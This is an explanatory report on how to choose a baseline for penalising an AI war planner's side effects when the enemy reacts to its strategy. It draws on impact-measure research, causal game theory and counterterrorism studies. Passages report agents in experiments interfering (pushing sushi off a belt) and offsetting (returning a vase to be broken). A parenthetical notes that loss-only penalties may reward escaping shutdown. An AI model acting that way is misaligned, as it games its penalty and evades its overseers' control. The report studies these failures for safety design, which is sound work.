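# Judging an AI war planner against what would otherwise have happened when the enemy reacts to its strategy

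## What is a baseline, and why is it hard to set in a war?

A side-effect penalty is a deduction from an AI system's score for harm the system causes while pursuing some other goal. To calculate the deduction, a designer has to compare the harm with a baseline, which is a state of the world, or a level of harm, that stands for what would otherwise have happened. AI safety researchers developed the idea in the 2010s, mostly using imaginary robots that break vases and small simulated worlds laid out as grids.

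A baseline is harder to set in a war. Suppose an AI system, the planner, proposes or chooses a military strategy. Civilians die in wars with or without such a system, so a designer who wants to penalize the planner for civilian deaths will want to count only the deaths it adds. But how many civilians would have died otherwise depends largely on what the enemy would have done, and the enemy decides that partly based on the planner's strategy.

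### Why penalise side effects at all

The case for a penalty starts from what objectives leave out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot whose task is to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but a real room contains too many breakable things to list. An objective that covers one aspect of the world effectively gives no weight to the rest, so a system that optimises it may do major damage for a tiny advantage. Similarly, a war planner scored only on how soon a city falls would score higher for shelling a market if that brought the surrender forward by an hour.

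Designers therefore add a general charge:

score = U(policy) − w × deviation(harm, baseline)

A policy is a complete rule for what a side does in every situation. U(policy) measures how well the policy does at the task, w is a weight, and the deviation is a rule that turns the gap between harm and baseline into a number. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) gives an early version, U = u − μR, in which R measures the AI's impact against a world where nobody ever turned it on. It puts an upper bound on u but none on R, so that even enormous success could not offset an enormous impact. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) applies the same subtraction at every time step.

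Much of this literature measures deviation from the baseline by how many fewer states of the world the agent can reach, or how much less able it is to pursue other goals. For a war planner, the obvious measure is civilian deaths, which makes harm a single number.

The weight also has to be chosen carefully. Krakovna and colleagues want it large enough that saving a few seconds does not justify breaking a vase, and small enough that a robot told to make an omelette will still break eggs. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) treat it as roughly expressing how strongly the designer suspects that the objective is wrong. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that a calibration procedure adjusts during operation, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. Choosing the weight still does not settle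 which baseline the deviation is measured from.

### Three baselines and an open door

The literature has three standard baselines, and one household example shows how they differ. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that opens the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. This report adds a person eating a sandwich in the kitchen.

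The simplest baseline is the **starting state**, the house as it was when the robot started work: door shut, vase whole, sandwich uneaten. A robot penalised for changes from that state has a reason to shut the door behind it, but also to take the sandwich away before anyone eats it, because an eaten sandwich counts as a change no matter who ate it. This is called interference, and Krakovna and colleagues produced it in their 2018 experiments. Their simulated agent had to walk to a goal past a conveyor belt that carried sushi to a hungry human. With a starting-state baseline and a penalty on lost options, the agent pushed the sushi off the belt, although this didn't get it to the goal any sooner.

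**Inaction from the start** compares the house with how it would look at the same moment if the robot had never acted. The person finishes the sandwich in that world too, so the robot gains nothing by interfering. The door stays shut and the vase stays whole, so the robot still has a reason to close the door. This baseline causes trouble when the task itself is a change, such as fetching milk. Without the robot there would be no milk in the house, so once it has collected its reward, it can reduce its penalty by pouring the milk away, which is called offsetting. In the 2018 experiments, the agent earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and under five of the eight penalties tried with this baseline, it then put the vase back on the belt to break. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) adds that undoing an old change can do severe harm, since other people may have made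 decisions that rely on that change.

Turner and colleagues introduced **inaction at each step** to stop offsetting. This baseline is the world in which the robot does nothing instead of its latest action. The robot gets no further penalty for keeping the milk, because each action is penalised only once. But once the door is open, doing nothing lets the wind blow in and knock over the vase. The broken vase is then the default, so the robot gets no penalty for leaving the door open. Designers usually fix this by predicting ahead and penalising the robot for the vase when it opens the door. The robot then gets the penalty whether or not it later closes the door, so it has no reason to close it. Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), gives a more serious case in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, where a car accelerates towards a red light and running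 over the pedestrian then becomes the default.

For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues recommended in 2020 that designers run the baseline from the beginning, but *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) compares the same three baselines and picks the one based on inaction at each step.

Researchers also disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that it should represent a safe policy, and they point out that doing nothing at the wheel of a moving car isn't safe. Krakovna and colleagues treat it as whatever happens by default, good or bad, because it is meant to filter out results the agent did not cause. For a war planner, the second view is more or less the only usable one, because the default in a war may be a massacre and there may be no safe policy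 to compare with.

### When somebody else is choosing

The human at the end of the sushi belt eats whatever arrives. He does not watch the robot, guess at its instructions or change his plans. This simplified the 2018 experiments, which computed the inaction baselines from a perfect model of the environment. The mathematics makes a similar simplification. These papers mostly describe the world as a Markov decision process, in which fixed probabilities determine what state follows from each state and action. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) adds a separate table of probabilities for how the world develops if nobody deploys the agent. Other people's behavior is included in these probabilities as part of the environment.

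Some work on baselines recognizes that people may react to an AI's presence or absence. Armstrong and Levinstein defined their baseline by imagining that a chance event blocks the AI's start signal, but conceded in a footnote that the AI's makers would probably just try to switch it on again. Lindner and colleagues observe that an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings, so "never deployed" and "deployed but idle" are different baselines. In a war, that difference could be large if the enemy knows the planner exists.

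Game theory is the standard tool for such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* article describes the field as covering situations in which one agent's best action depends on what it expects others to do. A best response is the policy that best serves a side's aims, given the other side's policy. An equilibrium is a pair of policies, each a best response to the other, so neither side gains by changing only its own policy.

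The distinction between a policy and an action also matters more in a war than it did in the house. On a day without a raid, the action "do not attack" looks identical to the policy "do not attack unless they raid us, and then attack."

### An invented war

The following game is invented, and none of its figures comes from a real conflict. A planner faces an enemy force near a city. It has three policies:

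- Hold: stay in position and do not attack, whatever happens.
- Strike: attack the enemy force.
- Deter: hold, but strike if the enemy raids.

The enemy can Wait, Raid, Entrench among the civilians, or Scorch the city. Civilian deaths, in hundreds, come out as follows.

| Planner's policy | Wait | Raid | Entrench | Scorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 10 | 60 | 15 | 200 |
| Strike | 25 | 70 | 40 | 200 |
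| Deter | 10 | 70 | 15 | 200 |

The enemy has its own aims, and civilian deaths don't measure how well it achieves them. Its payoffs are listed below, and higher numbers are better for the enemy.

| Planner's policy | Wait | Raid | Entrench | Scorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 3 | 5 | 2 | −5 |
| Strike | 1 | −1 | 2 | −4 |
| Deter | 3 | −1 | 2 | −5 |

Under Deter, the planner strikes if the enemy raids and otherwise holds, so the Deter rows take their values from the Strike and Hold rows. Deter against Raid therefore has the same values as Strike against Raid (70 hundred deaths, payoff −1).

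If the enemy knows the planner's policy and believes it, its best response is the option with the highest number in that policy's row of the second table. Against Hold, the best response is Raid, which is worth 5 to the enemy, and 6,000 civilians die. Against Strike, it is Entrench, worth 2 and just ahead of Wait at 1, and 4,000 die. Against Deter, it is Wait, worth 3, and 1,000 die. Scorching the city is the enemy's worst option in every row. Whether any of these pairs of policy and response is also an equilibrium depends on what the planner gains from each outcome, which the tables don't show.

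Against an enemy that waits, the planner does nothing under both Hold and Deter. Yet the enemy raids under Hold and waits under Deter, so 5,000 lives depend on an order that nobody ever has to carry out. A model with fixed probabilities for each state and action cannot represent this difference unless its states also record what the enemy believes about the planner's policy. A baseline defined only as "the planner does nothing" has the same problem, because it fits either policy.

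### When the baseline changes the choice

Sometimes none of this matters. Let h be the harm a policy leads to and b the baseline, and let the deviation be the plain difference h − b. Then

score = U − w(h − b) = U − wh + wb.

If b is the same for every policy, every policy receives the same bonus wb, and their order does not change. Turner and colleagues mention more generally that adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change which policy is best. A designer who uses the plain difference and a constant baseline is therefore just penalising deaths, and an error in b does not affect which policy is chosen.

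The result changes if the planner is penalized only for harm above the baseline, max(0, h − b). One version of the penalty that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018 has this form. The agent loses points for options it destroys and earns none for options it adds. This rule is attractive in a war because it doesn't penalize the planner for deaths that would have happened anyway. The next table shows the penalty under both rules with w = 1, for the deaths that follow from the enemy's best responses and for two possible baselines.

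| Rule and baseline | Hold (h = 60) | Strike (h = 40) | Deter (h = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h − b, with b = 10 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| h − b, with b = 60 | 0 | −20 | −50 |
| max(0, h − b), with b = 10 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| max(0, h − b), with b = 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the plain difference, Strike always costs 20 less than Hold and 30 more than Deter, whichever baseline applies. Under the other rule the higher baseline wipes out every difference between the policies. The planner then chooses on military gain alone, and a larger w does not help, since any multiple of zero is zero. (Turner and colleagues use the absolute difference, which penalises change in either direction. They have a good reason, because an agent that pays only for losses may find it worthwhile to escape being shut down. Applied to a death toll with b = 60, however, it would fine Deter 50 for saving 5,000 people.)

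The baseline also matters when it serves as a limit. Amodei and colleagues suggested giving an agent a "budget" of impact, and a military authority might well prefer a similar rule that rejects any plan that kills more civilians than would have died without it. With b = 10, only Deter passes. With b = 50, Strike passes too, and with b = 60 every plan does. Marklund and colleagues use their baseline in a similar way, as the threshold between beneficial and detrimental performance. To judge whether a shortfall is catastrophic, they measure how far performance has fallen towards a second, usually much lower reference value, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences.

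Finally, b may depend on what the planner does. Then wb is no longer a constant, and under the plain difference a planner gains as much by raising the baseline by a hundred deaths as by saving a hundred people. A baseline of inaction at each step already depends partly on the planner, because it starts from the situation that the planner's earlier moves produced. Once the planner has struck and the enemy has dug in among the civilians, the baseline includes the enemy's presence there, just as opening the door made the broken vase the default.

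If a war planner is penalized only for excess harm, or has to stay under a limit, somebody has to put a number on the baseline, b. In the invented war, that number depends on what the enemy would have done if the planner had held. If the enemy had raided, 6,000 people would have died. If it had entrenched anyway, 1,500 would have died, and if it had waited, 1,000. Strike leads to 4,000 deaths, so it is better than the first of these baselines and worse than the other two.

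## What does it mean to hold the enemy fixed, or to let it adapt?

Suppose the planner in the invented war struck, the enemy entrenched among the civilians, and 4,000 people died. A designer who imagines the war again with the planner holding can fill in the enemy's part in three ways:

- **Replayed actions.** The enemy does exactly what it did in reality.
- **A kept strategy.** The enemy follows the same rule as in reality, but the rule may call for a different action once the planner behaves differently.
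- **A fresh choice.** The enemy knows that the planner has a different policy and picks whatever serves it best against that policy.

A comparison holds the enemy fixed if it replays the enemy's actions or keeps the enemy's strategy. It lets the enemy adapt if the enemy chooses its strategy afresh, and the designer then needs a reaction function, a rule that gives the enemy's conduct for each policy the planner might adopt. In one such function, the enemy makes its best response to each policy, answering Hold with Raid, Strike with Entrench and Deter with Wait.

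### The same strike, counted three ways

The simplest method is to replay the enemy's actual move. The enemy entrenched in reality, so it also entrenches in the Hold baseline, where 1,500 people die. Strike therefore adds 2,500 deaths. If the enemy had waited in reality, 2,500 people would have died under Strike and 1,000 under Hold, so Strike would have added 1,500 deaths.

If the enemy can choose again in the baseline, it raids when the planner holds, and 6,000 people die. Compared with that baseline, striking saves 2,000 lives. The real war is the same as before, but the planner's measured effect has changed from 2,500 extra deaths to 2,000 lives saved.

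To hold the enemy's strategy fixed, the designer has to know what it was, and one observed action doesn't reveal it. Suppose the enemy's rule is to dig in when attacked and to raid when the planner holds. Against Hold, that rule leads to a raid and 6,000 deaths, and so does letting the enemy choose afresh. The two methods give different results when the planner's policy contains something the enemy can't see in the planner's behaviour. Deter, for example, looks just like Hold until a raid comes. An enemy that keeps its rule will raid, the planner will strike back, and 7,000 people will die, whereas an enemy that chooses afresh knows about the standing order to strike back and waits, and 1,000 die.

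The next table gives deaths in the baseline, in hundreds, when the planner really struck and the enemy really entrenched.

| Reference policy | Replayed actions | Kept strategy | Fresh choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 15 (Strike adds 25) | 60 (Strike saves 20) | 60 (Strike saves 20) |
| Deter | 15 (Strike adds 25) | 70 (Strike saves 30) | 10 (Strike adds 30) |

Some papers use wording that makes these methods easy to confuse. *MACIE* (2025) presents a method for explaining how several agents behave collectively. It replaces one agent's action with one from a baseline policy, which may act randomly or do nothing, and then simulates the rest with a causal model learned beforehand. The other agents respond only in ways that the learned model already contains, so this is a kept strategy, although the paper describes them as adapting. If the model had learned from planners that held without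 any standing order, it would predict a raid against Deter.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) describes a planning loop with the same feature. In each round, an AI agent infers its opponent's strategy from the history of play, simulates each of its own strategies against it, and picks the best. The agent can revise its guess in the next round, but within a round it holds the opponent's strategy fixed. Suppose a war planner worked like this and inferred that the enemy's rule was "dig in when attacked, raid whoever holds". It would expect 6,000 deaths under Hold, 4,000 under Strike and 7,000 under Deter. Deter would look worst, although it is the best of the three if the enemy knows about it and responds.

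An evaluator can still reasonably ask what would happen if the enemy kept its strategy. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (2025) formally defines this case. Some agents depart from their usual conduct while the rest follow a "causal strategy profile", in which each does what the causal model prescribes for it, given what the others do. The result is misleading only when someone treats it as a prediction of what an informed enemy would choose.

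### A diagram with two levels

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) represents the distinction in a single diagram. An ordinary causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. For the invented war, the nodes would be the planner's action, the enemy's action and the death toll. An intervention sets one variable from outside and deletes the arrows leading into it. Its effects then spread along the arrows leading out.

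Such a diagram shows what the enemy does, but not why it adopted its decision rule. Hammond and colleagues therefore give every variable an extra parent, which is the agent's decision rule if the variable is a decision, and otherwise the set of probabilities that governs the variable. Arrows between these extra nodes show which rules an agent would want to reconsider if another rule or probability changed. In the war, an arrow runs from the planner's rule to the enemy's, because the enemy's best rule depends on the planner's.

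The designer can then intervene on either level. A *post-policy* intervention changes the planner's action after both sides have settled on their rules. The enemy's action may still change if it sees what the planner does, but its rule stays the same, so this is a kept strategy. To replay the enemy's actions, the designer has to fix the enemy's action as well. A *pre-policy* intervention changes the planner's rule before the enemy chooses its own, and the enemy knows about the change. The designer solves the game before applying a post-policy intervention, but after applying a pre-policy one.

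Hammond and colleagues work through an example about hiring. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and decides whether to go to university. The firm sees only whether the worker went. The worker gains 5 from getting the job, and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. What does the worker get, on average, if forced to go to university?

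If the firm doesn't know that the worker was forced to go to university, the worker's payoff depends on which equilibrium the two were in. In one, every worker goes to university and the firm hires graduates. Forcing changes nothing, and the worker gets 5 minus an average cost of 1.5, which is 3.5. In another, no worker goes to university and the firm hires people without degrees. Since no graduates apply, the firm loses nothing by planning to reject them, and a worker forced to go to university is rejected and gets −1.5 on average. Hammond and colleagues report these two values. The firm could also hire graduates with some probability between 0 and 1, so any value from −1.5 to 3.5 is possible.

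Now suppose the firm knows, before it sets its rule, that the worker will go to university regardless. A degree then carries no information about the worker's temperament. The firm gains 0.5 on average by hiring and loses 0.5 by rejecting, so it hires. The worker gets 3.5, and this is the only possible outcome.

This example shows a weakness in keeping the enemy's strategy. If the planner has struck in every campaign so far, the enemy has never had to act on any plans it has for a planner that holds. Those plans could be almost anything without affecting the enemy's results so far. But a designer needs to know them to compare Strike with Hold while keeping the enemy's strategy.

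### More than one answer

Letting the enemy choose again doesn't always give a single number either. In the invented war, the enemy has one best response to each policy, but if waiting under Hold were worth 5 to it instead of 3, waiting and raiding would be equally good. The baseline would then be 1,000 or 6,000 deaths, depending on which the enemy chose, and Strike would either add 3,000 deaths or prevent 2,000.

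Hammond and colleagues therefore define the answer to a causal query as a set, with one member for each rational outcome. They suggest checking whether a statement holds in every equilibrium, reporting the highest or lowest value, or assigning probabilities to the policies. To judge whether Strike kills fewer people than would otherwise have died, a military authority could require this to be true for every rational reply. Strike would fail that test in the altered game.

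*A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the idea to steer agents towards a good equilibrium. It defines the effect of an intervention over the equilibria that remain afterwards, and proves that some intervention makes the desired outcome as likely as possible. A designer who is setting a baseline can't steer the agents and has to accept whichever equilibria the reference policy allows.

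The reference policy need not be part of any equilibrium. In the hiring example, Hammond and colleagues also consider a policy that sends half of all workers to university at random. No equilibrium of the original game contains this policy, but we can still work out what would happen under it. The firm hires everyone, and the worker's payoff averages 4.25. In the same way, a baseline in which the planner holds makes sense even if this planner would never choose to hold.

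A designer who judges the planner after the war has already seen what the enemy did, and must decide how much of that evidence to carry into the imagined war. Hammond and colleagues describe two approaches. One is to work out everyone's rules again from scratch, whatever the evidence showed. The other is to keep every rule that the intervention could not have affected. They use the first in most of the paper because it is simpler, but acknowledge that it may discard information.

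Chance causes a similar problem. Suppose the enemy tosses a coin each night to decide whether to raid, and it raided last night while the planner was attacking. If the same toss applies whether the planner attacks or holds, the enemy would still have raided had the planner held. If each case gets its own toss, the chance of a raid would have been one half. Hammond and colleagues assume separate tosses. Both assumptions fit the same records, so no amount of data about the enemy's past raids would show which is right.

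### When the enemy knows half of it

Hammond and colleagues stress that the two kinds of intervention differ in what the agents know, not in who moves first. In their framework, either all the agents know about an intervention or none of them do. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge removed this restriction in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024). They prove that, whichever changes each agent can see, one can arrange the changes in a sequence so that each agent's view of the game matches some stage of it. At each stage of the calculation, the agents who will see no further changes choose their policies, and then the next changes take effect.

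Deter can usefully be treated as a sequence of two changes, starting with the planner at Strike. The first change moves the planner to Hold, and the enemy sees this and chooses to raid. The second adds the secret order to strike back. The raid goes ahead, the planner retaliates, and 7,000 people die. The kept strategy gave the same figure, but here the enemy has made a new choice, and a good one given what it knew. If the order is public, the enemy waits and 1,000 people die. The sequence can also represent a bluff, in which the planner announces the order, the enemy decides to wait, and the planner then quietly cancels the order. Again 1,000 people die, because the enemy never tests the order.

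Mishra and colleagues give an example in which secrecy is just as harmful. A leader chooses between T and B, and a follower chooses between L and R. T is always better for the leader, so without any commitment they play T and L, and the leader gets 2. If the leader publicly commits to B, the follower's best response is R and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to B in secret, the follower still plays L and the leader should get 1, which is less than without any commitment. The paper's text gives this last payoff as 2, but the payoffs used in its own calculations make it 1.

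### How much of the effect runs through the enemy

When a designer reports that Strike saves 2,000 lives, the figure combines the harm done by the strike itself with the benefit of the enemy's reaction to it. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to separate the two. In its example, an AI system recommends treatments for a hospital patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override it. Suppose a different recommendation would probably have saved the patient. The recommended treatment might have been better, or the recommendation might merely have prompted the clinician to do something else.

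Triantafyllou and colleagues isolate the clinician's part by constructing a hybrid case, in which the AI's real recommendation stays in place but the clinician acts as he or she would have after the alternative recommendation. The difference in outcome between the hybrid case and reality is the *agent-specific effect*. When treatment lasts several steps, the clinician in the hybrid case acts as though the AI would keep responding to his or her decisions, even though the AI's actions stay as they were in reality. In their experiments, on an artificial graph and in a sepsis simulator, a large part of an action's effect often came through the other agents' responses.

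The same method applies to the invented war. Suppose the planner holds in reality, and the enemy follows its rule of digging in when attacked and raiding whoever holds. The enemy raids, and 6,000 people die. In the hybrid case, the planner still holds but the enemy digs in, as it would have done under a strike, and 1,500 die. The enemy's reaction to a strike therefore saves 4,500 lives. Striking an enemy that has already dug in raises the toll from 1,500 to 4,000, which loses 2,500 lives. Overall, striking instead of holding would save 2,000 lives.

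It matters that the calculation measures the strike's own effect after the enemy has reacted. Against an enemy that was still raiding, a strike would add only 1,000 deaths, from 6,000 to 7,000. Adding that figure to the 4,500 saved would give 3,500 lives saved, which is wrong. The same group deals with this in a follow-up paper. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, prove the following identity:

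total effect = agent-specific effect − reverse state-specific effect

The last term is the change from removing the action's direct influence on the surroundings while keeping everybody's reactions in place. In the invented war, this means switching from Strike back to Hold with the enemy still entrenched, which changes the death toll by 15 − 40 = −25, in hundreds of deaths. The identity is then −20 = −45 − (−25). In one of the group's simulated sepsis cases, overriding the AI at a single step would have given a failed treatment an 82% chance of success. Later decisions by the clinician and the AI accounted for 45.6% of that effect, and the patient's condition for 54.4%.

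The method keeps every agent's policy fixed, which is a serious limitation for judging deterrence. If the planner moves from Hold to Deter, an enemy that keeps its rule raids in both cases, so the method finds 1,000 extra deaths and attributes none of them to a change in the enemy's conduct. If the enemy learned about the standing order, the death toll would instead fall from 6,000 to 1,000, entirely because of the enemy's changed decision. To capture this effect, a designer would have to apply the split to the enemy's choice of policy as well as its moves.

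### Which comparison fits which decision

A fixed-enemy comparison fits actions that the enemy can't learn about in time to react. Suppose the planner has been striking every night for weeks and calls off one night's attack without the enemy knowing. The enemy is already dug in among civilians and will still be there in the morning. An evaluator using an adaptive comparison would assume that the enemy launches a raid when the strike is called off, though it has no reason to, and would wrongly credit each night's strike with preventing one.

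An adaptive comparison fits policies that the planner announces or follows for a long time. The enemy can infer a lasting policy from what the planner does, even if the planner tries to keep it secret. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) explains that security models usually let the defender commit to a random pattern of patrols, on the grounds that an attacker can watch and learn the pattern before choosing a target.

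Economists have a more exact test for the cases in between. In 1976 Robert Lucas warned that forecasts based on people's past behaviour can fail when policy changes, because people form new expectations. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest Policy Interventions*, reply that this depends on the size of the change. They call a change modest if it doesn't significantly shift people's beliefs about the kind of policy in place. In their model of American monetary policy since the Second World War, many changes the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest, though some still have economically meaningful effects. They find that a model with fixed reactions can reliably forecast the effects of these modest changes.

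A change can stay in this category even if it is announced. Harrison (2014) applies the test to announcements about the future path of interest rates, and treats the estimated effects as reliable only if the announcement is unlikely to make people revise their beliefs about how the central bank conducts policy. For a war planner, this suggests asking whether the enemy would conclude that it faces a different sort of opponent. Moving a strike from Tuesday to Wednesday probably wouldn't have that effect, even if the enemy heard about it, but giving up strikes altogether would once the enemy noticed. The test is probably harder to apply to an enemy than to a household with a mortgage, because an enemy has a strong reason to study small changes for signs of a larger one.

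### Is the adaptive comparison always the right one?

A baseline doesn't always have to let the enemy adapt. The enemy does make choices, but it can't respond to something it doesn't know about, as in the case of the cancelled strike.

A supporter of the adaptive comparison can answer that the enemy should respond only to what it could have known, and only once it could have known it. This seems right, and the framework of Mishra and colleagues more or less allows it. But the amendment removes most of the original claim's content, because a fixed-enemy comparison becomes the case in which the enemy knows nothing. The designer still has to establish what the enemy would have seen.

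The choice between holding the enemy fixed and letting it adapt may not affect the planner's decision. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) shows that for one class of security games, the defender should play the same strategy whether it commits first or both sides move at once. That helps someone planning patrols, but it doesn't help much with a baseline because the attacker's strategy changes between the two cases.

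The cancelled strike also doesn't show that a planner can safely use fixed-enemy comparisons every night. On any given night, holding appears to result in 2,500 fewer deaths than striking, if we apply the table's figures to a single night. But after a month of holding, the enemy will have noticed that the strikes have stopped and will start to raid. Each comparison is correct for its own night, but following them every night leads the planner into a policy of holding, which is the deadliest of the three policies.

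How long the enemy takes to notice therefore decides the matter. Suppose the planner gives up striking at the start of a campaign, and the enemy stays entrenched for a fraction *f* of the campaign before it begins to raid. If deaths build up evenly over time, the baseline, in hundreds, is

15*f* + 60(1 − *f*) = 60 − 45*f*

Strike leads to 40 deaths, which equals the baseline when *f* is 4/9. It therefore saves lives if the enemy would have reacted within about the first 44% of the campaign, and adds deaths if the enemy would have taken longer.

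## Do enemies adapt enough to change the answer?

Much of the evidence on whether real enemies react to a change of policy, and how strongly, comes from research on terrorism. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) describes the usual economic model, in which a government chooses its measures and terrorists then choose their attacks in response. The best-documented test of the assumption that terrorists respond this way began in January 1973, when American airports introduced metal detectors.

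### Metal detectors and the attacks that replaced hijackings

Hijackings fell sharply after the detectors arrived. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, asked what happened to other kinds of attack. They used quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and combined two statistical tools, vector autoregression and intervention analysis. Vector autoregression predicts the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of every type. Intervention analysis adds a switch that is off before a policy starts and on afterwards. In its simplest form, the combination looks like this:

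y(t) = a + B·y(t−1) + c·D(t) + e(t)

Here y(t) is the list of attack counts in quarter t, and a is a list of constants. B records how attacks of one type tend to follow attacks of another, D(t) is 0 before the detectors and 1 from then on, and e(t) is random variation. The list c has one entry for each type of attack, so the method can detect a fall in hijackings and a rise in kidnappings at the same time.

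Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but that kidnappings, assassinations and "barricade missions", in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages, increased. Fortifying embassies led to fewer barricade missions but more assassinations in the long run.

Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, estimated the average size of these changes. They searched more than 20,000 studies of terrorism and found only seven that evaluated a counterterrorism measure with at least moderate rigour and fell within their expertise. Five of these covered airport security measures, which on average reduced hijackings by 6.3 per period (usually a quarter) and increased other attacks by 6.8.

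Suppose both averages are accurate. In a fixed-enemy comparison, an evaluator assumes that the attackers' other plans would have been the same with or without detectors, and so credits the detectors with preventing 6.3 attacks a quarter. In an adaptive comparison, the evaluator also estimates how many kidnappings and assassinations there would have been if hijacking had stayed easy, and subtracts the 6.8 attacks that replaced the hijackings. On that estimate, the detectors would have increased the total by about 0.5 attacks a quarter.

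Official ratings can depend on this choice. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that grades crime-prevention practices, rates airport screening "Promising" because it reduces hijackings. The same page reports the rise in other attacks, but the rating covers only hijackings.

Some evidence of adaptation also doesn't depend on counting other attacks. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, studied attempts as well as successes and found that new attempts became less likely once metal detectors and police at checkpoints made arrest more certain. If hijackers had carried on as before, the detectors would have caught more of them, but they would have made just as many attempts.

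### How firm is one-for-one substitution?

In a popular version of this finding, some other attack replaced every prevented hijacking. Bocchino's University of Alabama news article, *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, reports that Enders found "a 1-1 substitution" into complex operations such as kidnappings, and that the detectors did not change the total number of incidents.

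Lum and colleagues' pooled estimate is weak evidence that other attacks replaced hijackings one for one. When they combined hijackings with other attacks, the average change was −0.96 (95% confidence interval −2.91 to 1.00), which they could not distinguish from zero. One-for-one replacement would leave the total number of attacks unchanged, but this figure is an average over findings. Suppose three studies each find the same fall of 6 hijackings, and one of them also finds that kidnappings, bombings and assassinations each rose by 4. The six findings average −1, although the total number of attacks rose by 6. The categories also overlap, because one bombing can count again as an "event with deaths". Lum and colleagues describe their pooling as illustrative only.

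The findings are also not very independent of one another. Of the 16 results on airport security they list, 13 come from papers by Enders and Sandler, some with Jon Cauley, and all 13 use versions of the same chronology of attacks. The method compares the years before 1973 with the years after and has no comparison group of attackers who never faced a detector, so anything else that changed around then could distort the result.

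Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, used a different database and studied only groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived. They tested for displacement, in which a group switches to another kind of attack, and for its opposite, a "diffusion of benefits", in which attacks also fall where nobody added protection. Criminologists have often seen diffusion after measures against ordinary crime. Hsu and Apel found a complex mixture of displacement and diffusion across methods of attack, targets and weapons.

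The evidence that attackers adapted is fairly good, but the one-for-one claim is weak. A comparison that assumes the enemy doesn't adapt probably overstates the detectors' benefit, but nobody has shown that the benefit was zero.

Counting attacks also leaves out how deadly they are, which a side-effect penalty would have to include. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that when terrorists bypassed protected buildings and attacked people instead, there may have been fewer attacks but more harm to people. Even a comparison that accounts for the enemy's adaptation could therefore overstate the benefit if it is based on the number of attacks.

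### Shelling in Chechnya

The research that Lum and colleagues reviewed includes evidence on how enemies reacted to the American air raid on Libya in 1986, which followed the bombing of a Berlin discotheque. In the short run, terrorist attacks rose by about 15 per period, with a wide confidence interval of 3 to 27, and most of the increase was threats and minor bombings. Enders and Sandler found that the raid and the tougher laws that preceded it had no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against American interests.

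Such raids are rare, and governments choose when to launch them, so it's hard to say what would have happened otherwise. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) examines a case in which much of the timing was random. It covers 159 Russian artillery strikes on or near populated places in Chechnya between 2000 and 2005. About 71% came from a base at Shali, where gunners followed a doctrine called harassment and interdiction, under which they were to fire at random intervals on random days, without evidence of enemy movement. Lyall attributes the rest, from a base at Khankala, mainly to drunkenness and accidents.

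Lyall paired each shelled village with an unshelled one that was similar in population, poverty, altitude and several other characteristics, including recent insurgent attacks and Russian sweeps. He then counted insurgent attacks in both villages for 90 days before and after the strike. He did the same for nearby villages to see whether the insurgents had moved there. The table gives the average number of attacks per village.

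| Villages | 90 days before | 90 days after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelled | 2.11 | 1.50 | −0.61 |
| Matched, not shelled | 2.15 | 2.05 | −0.10 |
| Neighbours of shelled villages | 1.55 | 1.43 | −0.12 |
| Neighbours of matched villages | 1.72 | 1.62 | −0.10 |

Attacks fell in both groups, but by an average of 0.51 more in the shelled villages, which is 24% of their earlier level. Over all the strikes, that comes to about 81 fewer attacks (95% confidence interval 28 to 136). There is no sign that attacks moved to neighbouring villages.

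A post on the blog Duck of Minerva argues that the shelling is hard to call random because harassment fire follows a pattern. Lyall concedes that the Russians may have had private information about particular villages, which is why he matched villages instead of relying on chance alone. His checks are reassuring, since altitude, the best single predictor of shelling, scored only 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

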